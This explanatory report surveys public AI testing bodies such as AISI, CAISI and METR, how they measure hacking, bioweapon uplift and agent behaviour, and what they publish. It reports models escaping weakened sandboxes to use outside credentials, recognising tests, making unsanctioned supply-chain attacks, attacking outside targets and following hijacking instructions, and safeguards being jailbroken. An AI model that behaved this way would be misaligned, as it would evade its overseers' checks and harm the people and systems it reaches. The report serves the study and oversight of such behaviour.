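# Public testing bodies for dangerous AI behaviour

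## What is a public testing body for AI, and why do people want one?

A public testing body for AI is a permanent organisation, independent of AI companies, that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour and publishes its findings. No organisation yet fits the whole description, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the nonprofit METR each do part of the work. Much of what the public knows about the dangers of a new AI model still comes from the company that sells it.

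### Models, agents and tests

The systems at issue are general-purpose, so a single model can write an essay, answer a medical question and produce working computer code. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls such a model "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. Developers are the companies and laboratories that train these models.

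Most people use AI models as chatbots. A model becomes an agent when someone connects it to a web browser, a command line or a company's email and lets it work through a job of many steps by itself. This matters for safety because a chatbot's mistake is bad text, but an agent can delete files or move money before anyone has read its output.

Safeguards are the training, filters and account checks that developers use to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Much of a product's safety can depend on them, as two Anthropic products show. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. If a Fable user asks for code that exploits a security hole, a filter blocks the request and a different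 Anthropic model answers instead, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, and those are different things to measure. A capability test finds out what a system can do when testers push it to its best performance. A behaviour test finds out what it tends to do when nobody tells it to misbehave. Driving has both. The examiner who asks a learner to park in a tight space is running a capability test. A hidden speed camera is a behaviour test, since practically every driver is able to keep to the limit and the camera records who does. (Drivers who spot the camera slow down, and AI testers have the same trouble.)

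A common capability test for AI is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which an agent has to break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of text. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes the institute's use of these exercises. It also describes elicitation, which means rewriting prompts, adding tools, training the model further on the task and getting round its safeguards to find out how capable it really is. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2's capabilities differently, using 1,829 software vulnerabilities that other people had already found and published. Pogorelec reported that the model rediscovered 89.6% of them.

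That figure doesn't show whether the model would ever look for a vulnerability without being asked. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of catastrophic risk, argues that proof of an ability reveals little about when a system will use it. Tendencies also affect what a system achieves. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with excellent communication skills but little inclination to manipulate, which will probably do worse at persuasion than its skills suggest. Its experiments compared systems of similar ability and found that differences in traits such as risk aversion led to predictable differences in task performance. Measuring only ability or only conduct therefore misses something.

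### Five jobs that people confuse

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that runs payrolls. A tester gives the agent a mock payroll, leaves an administrator's password where the agent could find it and save some time, and measures how often the agent uses it.

An auditor examines the company more than the agent. It checks whether the company ran the tests it promised in its safety policy, who approved the release, and whether internal records match public claims. Brundage and colleagues want such audits for frontier developers, with deep access to non-public information. A certifier compares the product or the company with a written standard and formally states that it passes, so that customers can rely on the certificate without reading the evidence. An accident investigator works out what happened and why after the agent has paid March's wages into the wrong accounts. A regulator makes binding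 rules and can fine the company or take the product off the market.

One organisation can hold several of these jobs, which is partly why people confuse them, but the jobs need different powers and different evidence. A tester can report that the agent used the password in three runs out of a hundred without judging whether three is too many. Calling that result a pass or a failure requires a standard or a rule. In this report, a public testing body does the first job and publishes the results. It may supply evidence to people who do the other four.

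### Permanent, independent and public

Permanence is an important part of the definition because developers keep changing their systems after release, and users keep finding new things to do with them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate when it was reached can mislead within days or weeks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes a similar position on agents. Their approval cannot be a single decision, because they need reassessment as they operate. A permanent body can also prepare in advance. AISI designs its tests, and even drafts the form of its reports, before a new model arrives, so that staff can start at once when a release is close. Its lightest round of automated testing takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A committee assembled for one model would still be hiring staff during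 that time. It would also have no earlier results for comparison, and a score for one model means little until other models or people have taken the same test.

Testers need independence in choosing which dangers to look for, as well as in scoring the results. AISI counts freedom from conflicts of interest in that choice among the main things an outside tester offers. If the developer chooses, every number in the report can be correct even though nobody ran the test that might have revealed a danger. Hiring an outside tester does not solve this by itself. Brundage and colleagues found that when developers give outsiders access to non-public information, they mostly do so under private contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

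Testing may still do good if the results aren't published. A developer can repair a safeguard after a private warning, and a government can prepare for a threat. But a hospital about to buy the system learns nothing, and neither do voters or rival testers who might have spotted a mistake in the method. If the body reports only to ministers, outsiders also can't tell whether it found nothing or found something terrible.

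### What developers do now

Developers currently test their own models and publish the results, usually in a system card, a long document that accompanies the release. Some developers publish more than this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the company's argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and lists ways the argument could fail, including that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

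When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it rated the model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. Part of the evidence came from a test with a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted how often the model used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec reported that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, a model from earlier in the year.

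The fall from 39% to 3.1% is large, but how much it means depends on what was counted. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, a later paper by Anthropic researchers O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), describes a test that is probably the same one or a closely related one. Siren gives a model a routine task in a flawed sandbox and places something outside the sandbox that would help the model finish. According to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, Siren has 26 such sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, and its task descriptions may add urgency but never give permission to leave.

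Anthropic counted how often models reached outside the sandbox or tried to, how often they used what was there, and how often they used it without reasonable authorisation. On the last and most serious count, Mythos 5 scored 25.8%, while Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models scored between 0.6% and 1.6%. But the same new models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Whoever runs the test could accurately report their rate as about one in four or about one in a hundred, and decides which figure to emphasise. Anthropic published both and cautioned that neither is the probability of trouble in ordinary use.

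An outsider can do a lot with a developer's report, such as compare models, read the definitions and look for gaps in the reasoning. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) did this for the Mythos 5.2 system card. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the "low" rating, but complained that on biological threats Anthropic had not made clear what higher score would have crossed its danger threshold. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) looked at the card's evidence on test awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit, Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and linked that recognition to a concrete choice the model made. But the card gives little or no estimate, cheema objected, of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

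The rating itself is harder to check. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the Mythos 5 system card, which had given the alignment risk (roughly, the risk from a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) as "low" where the body of the document had "very low". A careful reader could catch that slip. But the correction means that Mythos 5, with its 39% score, had a lower risk rating than Mythos 5.2, with its 3.1%. Anthropic moved from "very low" to "low" with Mythos 5.1, in September, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had left it less certain about its models. The change seems sensible, but it also shows that the rating does not follow from the published percentages. The rating is a judgement based on everything the company knows, and outsiders see only some of that.

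Outsiders also cannot easily repeat the work, because Anthropic ran the Siren models without the safeguards in its products, and the public cannot get them in that state. METR and AISI did test Mythos 5.2, but the system card that reports their findings is the developer's own document. A company can also leave things out. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the August report for disclosing alarming information that the company had no duty to share, but he had to make his approval conditional on the worst not being missing, as any reader of a self-published report must.

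### The case for a public body, and the case against

People who want a public testing body argue that buyers and lawmakers lack evidence about dangerous AI behaviour. A hospital can find out within a week whether an agent writes accurate notes, but it cannot find out whether the agent would use a password it happened to find when a task got difficult. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers, in which acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may allow the harm to happen first. Independent measurements would shorten the wait for data, though they would not remove the dilemma.

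Developers, meanwhile, benefit from favourable test results, which can affect what they report even if nobody lies. A company under pressure to release can choose the more flattering of two reasonable counts, or stop searching a little early. It can also miss things by accident. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had got into real computer systems during tests, but the search left out a set of transcripts that contained another case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company noticed the omission while assembling files to share with METR.

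A public body could also run the same test on every developer's models. Siren's published results compare Claude models only with each other, so they don't help a customer choose between Claude and a competitor. Brundage and colleagues point out that consumer products, company accounts and food supplies get more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI does.

The main argument against a public testing body is that the science of testing is not yet mature enough to support public verdicts. AISI itself wrote in 2024 that independent evaluations could not yet certify a model as safe, though it thought them critical for encouraging developers to do better. Tests have improved since then, but Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability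 could go unnoticed. A test also covers only a few tasks under a few conditions, and customers may use the model with very different tools and permissions.

On this view, a public body could do harm because people would trust its results. Readers already discount a company's praise for its own product, but they might not discount a government institute's findings. A clean result that later proved wrong would have led people to skip precautions they would otherwise have taken. Mowshowitz's complaint about thresholds also applies to a public tester, which has no firmer basis for a verdict than a private one if nobody has settled in advance what score counts as dangerous.

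Supporters can answer that the weaknesses of the science affect developers' own tests just as much, and that a flawed test is still better run by someone with no stake in the result than by the developer. They can also propose that the body publish measurements, not verdicts, and that each finding state its assumptions and expire when they no longer hold, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits. Sceptics reply that journalists and buyers will quickly turn "we found no sign of this behaviour under these conditions" into "safe" despite the caveats, so the disagreement is partly about AI testing and partly about how people read official findings.

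## Which organisations do this work now, and how much do they publish?

Existing testers differ widely in what they publish. AISI and CAISI are the main government testers, and METR is the best-known private one. Two other organisations do related work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies that compare testing methods and try to agree on them. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which the American nonprofit Common Sense Media launched in 2026, focuses on children and teenagers.

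AISI is far better funded than CAISI. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI has roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government money, and put CAISI's budget for the year at about $10 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put CAISI's budget at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year loan. It also reported that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, which would mean CAISI had about 30 people.

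| Organisation | Founder | Legal status | Money and staff | What it tests | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | UK government, 2023 | Part of a ministry; not a regulator | £360m in government backing; about 100 staff | Hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy, safeguards, effects on society | Research, software, a report on trends, some reports on named models |
| CAISI | US government, as the US AI Safety Institute | Office inside a federal standards agency | About $15m this year; about 30 staff | Hacking, biological and chemical risks, foreign models | Reports on Chinese models, guidelines for testers |
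| METR | Beth Barnes, as ARC Evals | Nonprofit | Donations | What agents can do by themselves | Methods and reports on named models; some findings appear in developers' documents |
| International Network | US government, with other governments, 2024 | Network of government bodies | – | Joint trials of testing methods | Agreed practices and open questions |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Common Sense Media, 2026 | Nonprofit initiative | – | Risks to young users | Its parent rates named products |

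### How AISI came to name models

The British government launched AISI in November 2023, at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In its first publication policy, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), AISI said it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results and hold back proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests. It also said that decisions about releasing AI systems belonged to the companies.

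By its first anniversary, in November 2024, AISI had evaluated 16 models. It said then that it could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material. That winter, AISI and its American counterpart published joint reports on pre-release tests of two named models, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In November 2025, AISI published a third report, on tests for signs of unintended aims in three Claude models.

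Those were exceptions. In December 2025, after testing more than 30 models, the institute acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had mainly shared its results inside government and with AI companies. It said it was now publishing more because AI was developing extraordinarily fast and the public needed data to understand the change. The government's reasons, given in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), were to build trust, counter hype and misinformation, and showcase the institute's technical work.

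AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools two years of results to show how fast models' abilities are growing. The best models' success rate on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to more than 40% by mid-2025. On simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though AISI had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves. For most tests, AISI ran each task ten times per model. It withheld the details of high-risk tasks and warned that it may generally underestimate what models can do at their best.

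These numbers are useful to a minister who wants to know how quickly to prepare. They are much less useful to someone choosing a product, because AISI deliberately avoided comparing specific models or developers. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, an attack that overrides safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. But one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to break for biological misuse as another from six months earlier. The published chart labels the more resistant model "Model B", so readers can't tell whose safeguards were stronger.

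AISI named models more often in 2026. The blog of AISI shows four reports that year, up to 26 October, with a single named model as their main subject:

- Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in April, on hacking ability.
- OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in the spring, also on hacking ability. It was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish.
- Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July. This was a joint assessment of hacking ability with CAISI.
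- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in September, on its conduct. In simulations it made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other systems rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

The count would be five if it included AISI's October study of why Mythos 5 attacked outside targets during one of the institute's own tests. It excludes comparisons of several models, such as a July post on how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. Either way, the number is small for an organisation that tested more than 30 models in its first two years. If AISI has kept up that pace, most of the models it tests still don't get their own public report.

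When testing bodies do publish, they can do so quickly. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and The New York Times noted that security experts cited them widely. Anthropic had kept the model from the public because of its hacking ability, and no other government organisation outside the United States could test it.

AISI released Inspect, its free testing software, in April 2024 and dozens of ready-made tests for it later that year, so outsiders can reuse much of what it uses for testing. But it doesn't release its most sensitive tests, and The New York Times reported that it shares a lot of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Marta Granados Hernández, a Google Public Policy Fellow who wrote about the institute for the think tank CEPA, was therefore too generous when she praised it for publishing its methods and findings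 on Inspect and not keeping them proprietary.

Some of that private work plainly has value. According to Granados Hernández, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all of them were fixed before the model's release in 2025. Publishing the details before the fixes would have been reckless. That risk justifies withholding the method of an attack, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold how long the attack took or which company's model it worked on.

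### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

The American institute has had three names. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI in June 2025. It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement (NIST, 2025). The government then replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026). The centre's new name was in use by late October, when FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covered Scale AI's new test of chemistry risks. Nearly all the centre's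 published tests date from its time as CAISI, so the older name is clearer here.

The NIST centre's duties go well beyond testing. The official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, calls it the industry's main point of contact in the US government. It leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, and assesses both American systems and those of "adversary" countries. It also has to guard against foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome and help secure American dominance of international standards, so it has reasons to care how American models look.

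CAISI's first large public evaluation appeared in September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The differences in safety were larger. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

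Those findings are serious for anyone who might build a product on DeepSeek, but the announcement presented them in political terms. Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A test of three Chinese models cannot show that relying on foreign AI in general is either.

CAISI then evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* rated it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but behind the leading American models. The next DeepSeek report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, followed in May 2026. It was more careful than the first DeepSeek report and more interesting as a measurement.

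To combine results from different benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. The method gives each model *i* an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*. The chance that the model solves the task is then

p*ᵢⱼ* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)

where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability and difficulty are equal, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted these values to the scores, giving equal weight to five fields (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and put the models on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task where V4 Pro had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

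On this measure V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, which was some eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, it had looked about as good as American models only two months old. CAISI's result differed partly because it used tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including some that were not public. The gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 varied a lot by subject. GPT-5.5 scored 71% on one set of hacking exercises and V4 Pro an estimated 32%, but the two were nearly level in mathematics.

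In July CAISI released two more reports within a week. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, but it may have been harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models.

The other was the joint assessment with AISI, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes published it a week after Moonshot released the model and before the weights were due to be available for download. They tested Kimi K3 on a cyber range, a simulated computer network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished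 the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 tasks involving real flaws in browser software, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so on 20 tasks on average.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying any of this. The institutes acknowledged that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that the overall estimate of the model's hacking ability rested on a single benchmark.

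### Has CAISI published the same about American models?

NIST's news list shows no CAISI report on an American model since the body took that name in June 2025. All the named models it has publicly evaluated since then are Chinese, and a later news item concerns another Chinese model, GLM-5.3. The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 date from 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute.

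In its newer reports, CAISI uses American models as the standard against which it measures Chinese ones. The DeepSeek V4 Pro report, for example, gives GPT-5.5's score on a hacking benchmark but does not describe GPT-5.5's own weaknesses, such as how its safeguards fail. CAISI must know more than it publishes, since the Kimi K3 assessment used American closed-weight models with their system-level safeguards switched off.

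CAISI publishes evaluations of Chinese frontier models partly because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to. But this selection creates a bias even if the scores are accurate. If a tester publishes the faults of one country's models but not another's, readers will get the wrong idea of how the two compare on anything the tester left out.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and objected that the V4 Pro report showed a widening gap between the United States and China when independent measurements showed a roughly constant one. CAISI's text is milder than its chart, describing the American lead as tending to be about eight months. Anticipating some suspicion, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It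 also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a finding that would not have appeared in pure propaganda. The measurements look respectable to me only in that anyone can inspect the method, and the choice of subjects remains the bigger problem.

The problem of independence got worse during 2026. Transformer reported that in April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). In November the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISI, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

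The administration also reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, attributed this account to several people familiar with the matter, and Transformer reported the halt as fact. By November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But its reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, came out in July, after the reported order, and the centre has since asked for public comments on draft guidelines for testers.

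CAISI still tests American models in private, and outsiders can see little of its work. Transformer credited it with some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, but noted that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. In September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism of the government's testing framework by the group Protect Democracy. The agencies had revealed very little about the framework.

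### METR, the International Network and the youth institute

METR began as ARC Evals, a team that Beth Barnes led inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It is now an independent nonprofit that relies on donations. It has specialised in what agents can do without help. In one early demonstration, which AISI showed at the Bletchley summit, an agent's only instruction was to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered for the test. The agent made a plan, researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but failed to set up an account to send it from.

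METR's most influential idea is probably its method of measuring such abilities on one scale. Testers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, then find the length of task that a model completes half the time. AISI used this method in its Trends Report and found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. METR publishes results for named American models. Its August 2025 report on GPT-5 put the task length for that model at a little over two hours. METR disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review and approve the text before publication.

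The International Network mainly publishes advice on testing, and does not test models for the public in this way. The US institute founded it in November 2024, and its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have run joint trials of agent testing, covering fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. In February 2026 they published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests, announced in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Shared methods matter because a British score and a Japanese score for the same model are hard to compare if the two testers gave it different tools or computing time. NIST also said that American participation was meant to "reflect American values, and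 counter authoritarian influence".

The Youth AI Safety Institute comes from Common Sense Media, which is known for telling parents which films, games and apps suit which ages. Common Sense Media had already rated AI products by name, and in 2025 it rated the versions of Google's Gemini for children and teenagers "high risk". Parents can act on such a rating at once, which most could not do with a score on a hacking benchmark. But the ratings cover a narrower set of dangers, and a product that is suitable for a twelve-year-old may run on a model that is very good at breaking into computers.

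### How close does each come?

A public testing body is permanent, independent of developers and open about its findings. The International Network may well last, and governments, not companies, run it, but it publishes methods rather than results. The youth institute can draw on the most consumer-friendly model of publication, but it is too new to count as permanent, and its independence will depend on who funds it.

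METR has operated for several years and names the models it tests. Its funding from donations gives it some independence from the AI companies, but it needs their cooperation to test unreleased models. This can limit what it publishes. OpenAI, for example, had the right to approve the GPT-5 report. Because METR is small and private, it has no duty to test any particular model.

CAISI has government money and expertise, and it does publish, which makes its record on American models more conspicuous. Its future is also uncertain. Transformer reported that Congress had not written the centre's responsibilities into law, and described a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would do so and allow it $20 million. The bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but would not by itself require it to publish what it finds about an American company.

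AISI comes closest. It has worked continuously for three years, is funded by the government, and has published unflattering findings about models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. But AISI is part of a ministry, and in November 2024 it described a planned move to a statutory footing as critical to getting the power and independence it needed. Its original policy promised the public only some of its results, chosen by AISI itself.

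## Which dangerous behaviours should it test for, and how is each test done?

Testers look for five kinds of danger: hacking, help with biological or chemical weapons, unsanctioned action by agents, weak safeguards, and harm to people who use chatbots every day. Scores have to be read differently in each area, because a high score indicates a more dangerous model in hacking tests but a safer product in safeguard tests. Testers need only one successful break-in to prove that a model can hack, but they can't prove that it will behave well in its next run, even if it did so in the previous hundred.

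### Hacking ability

Testers check for hacking ability because an AI agent could help someone with little skill break into a hospital or a power company, or help a skilled attacker hit many targets at once. They usually begin with short exercises. AISI has 95 of these at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as finding flaws in websites and breaking codes, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4%, and Claude Mythos Preview had 68.6%.

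A real intrusion is a long chain of such steps, and a model that can do each one may still fail to combine them. Cyber ranges test the whole chain. Testers simulate a company's network, then give the agent one machine on it, some hacking tools and a goal. The agent types a command, reads the result and decides what to try next, sometimes for more than a day, until it succeeds or reaches its limit on time or computing. In AISI's earlier ranges, the builders left a weak route for models to find, so testers could count how many of its steps each model completed. GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of one such range, The Last Ones, in two of ten attempts.

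Zero Energy, which AISI made public on 1 December 2026, has no deliberately planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls it the institute's hardest range to date. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has separate sections for general business, management systems and research, and protective software runs on its machines. The agent started with a network connection but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research section without being told how.

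AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) takes the five hours in its title from the fastest run, which cost about $50. The median run is a better guide to what an attacker could expect. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but it may still fail sometimes. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would have no failures in about one in twenty sets of twelve runs.

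Besides applying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for much longer.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these runs. That was the right way to measure ability, because a clever user may get round the safeguards and some approved users get a version with fewer of them. But AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the results don't reflect performance in public use. The 12 out of 12 result therefore doesn't measure how likely a member of the public would be to succeed in using the product to break into a company.

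Zero Energy was also easier than a real target in some ways. Nobody was watching the network, so the models didn't have to hide from security staff. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares this to an attack by someone who already has some access to the network. The result is therefore better evidence of how well the models can move through a network than of how well they can get into one. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

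*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing firm Irregular, reached a milder conclusion, reporting that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two testers probably mean different things by "hardened". Irregular's scores also show why long tests are useful. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly the same on its short network-attack challenges (100% and 94%), but on Zero Energy one of them solved every completed run and the other solved none.

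However, Irregular scored the models at 52% and 51% on evading detection. Zero Energy didn't test that skill, so a company with alert security staff may be safer than AISI's result suggests.

A low score shows only that a model did poorly under the conditions of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different prompts, and AISI describes even the successful results as "a floor, not a ceiling". High scores are easier to interpret. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, the top level of its own safety policy. One criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. AISI concluded that its results support the rating. A high score can therefore help show that a model has reached a defined level of danger, as well as how it ranks against other models. OpenAI wrote this threshold,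 however, and a public testing body would need its own.

### Help with biological or chemical weapons

The worry here is that an AI could help someone who wants to kill many people but lacks the training. Testers measure parts of the work using tasks that are safe to set, because nobody should let a volunteer try to make a weapon.

Knowledge is the easiest part to measure. AISI has private question sets in biology and chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or comparable experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook the biologists at the start of 2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored about 1.6 times the biologists' score, or roughly 61%.

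Once models know more than the experts, higher test scores reveal little about danger, because a lack of knowledge is no longer what holds a would-be attacker back. So AISI also has models write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for laboratory procedures. Two grading models score each protocol out of ten, and a score below five means the protocol lacks something essential. AISI checked some of the protocols in a laboratory to see whether the scores could be trusted.

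Models first wrote feasible protocols for these tasks in late 2024. They have since become up to 90% better than human experts at helping people work out why an experiment went wrong. This help may matter more than the protocols, since beginners' experiments usually go wrong. But the models still had gaps in 2025. For example, they could find the genetic material for a design task in online databases but struggled to complete the design.

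Testers run a separate uplift study to measure how much a model helps a person who can already use a search engine. The study compares people who have AI help with people who don't. AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol for a virology procedure, some using frontier models and others using only the internet. The people with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

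A public report should give both groups' success rates as well as the odds ratio, because readers can easily mistake the ratio for how many times more people succeeded. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 1 to 9, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of about 34% with AI, which is 3.4 times as high rather than 4.7. At the two ends of the interval, the rate would be 24% or 47%. If half of the internet group had succeeded, the same ratio would give a rate of 82% with AI.

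The study is good evidence that AI helps beginners write feasible protocols. It is much weaker evidence that AI helps them make weapons, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. A finding that AI gave no advantage would also be limited, because it would apply only to the model, task and group of volunteers tested. AISI's figures stop at October 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

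The danger now extends beyond chatbots to specialised biological AI tools, and some developers control who can use them. In October 2026 AISI published a test of whether coding agents could rebuild such tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the originals will be less effective.

### Unsanctioned action

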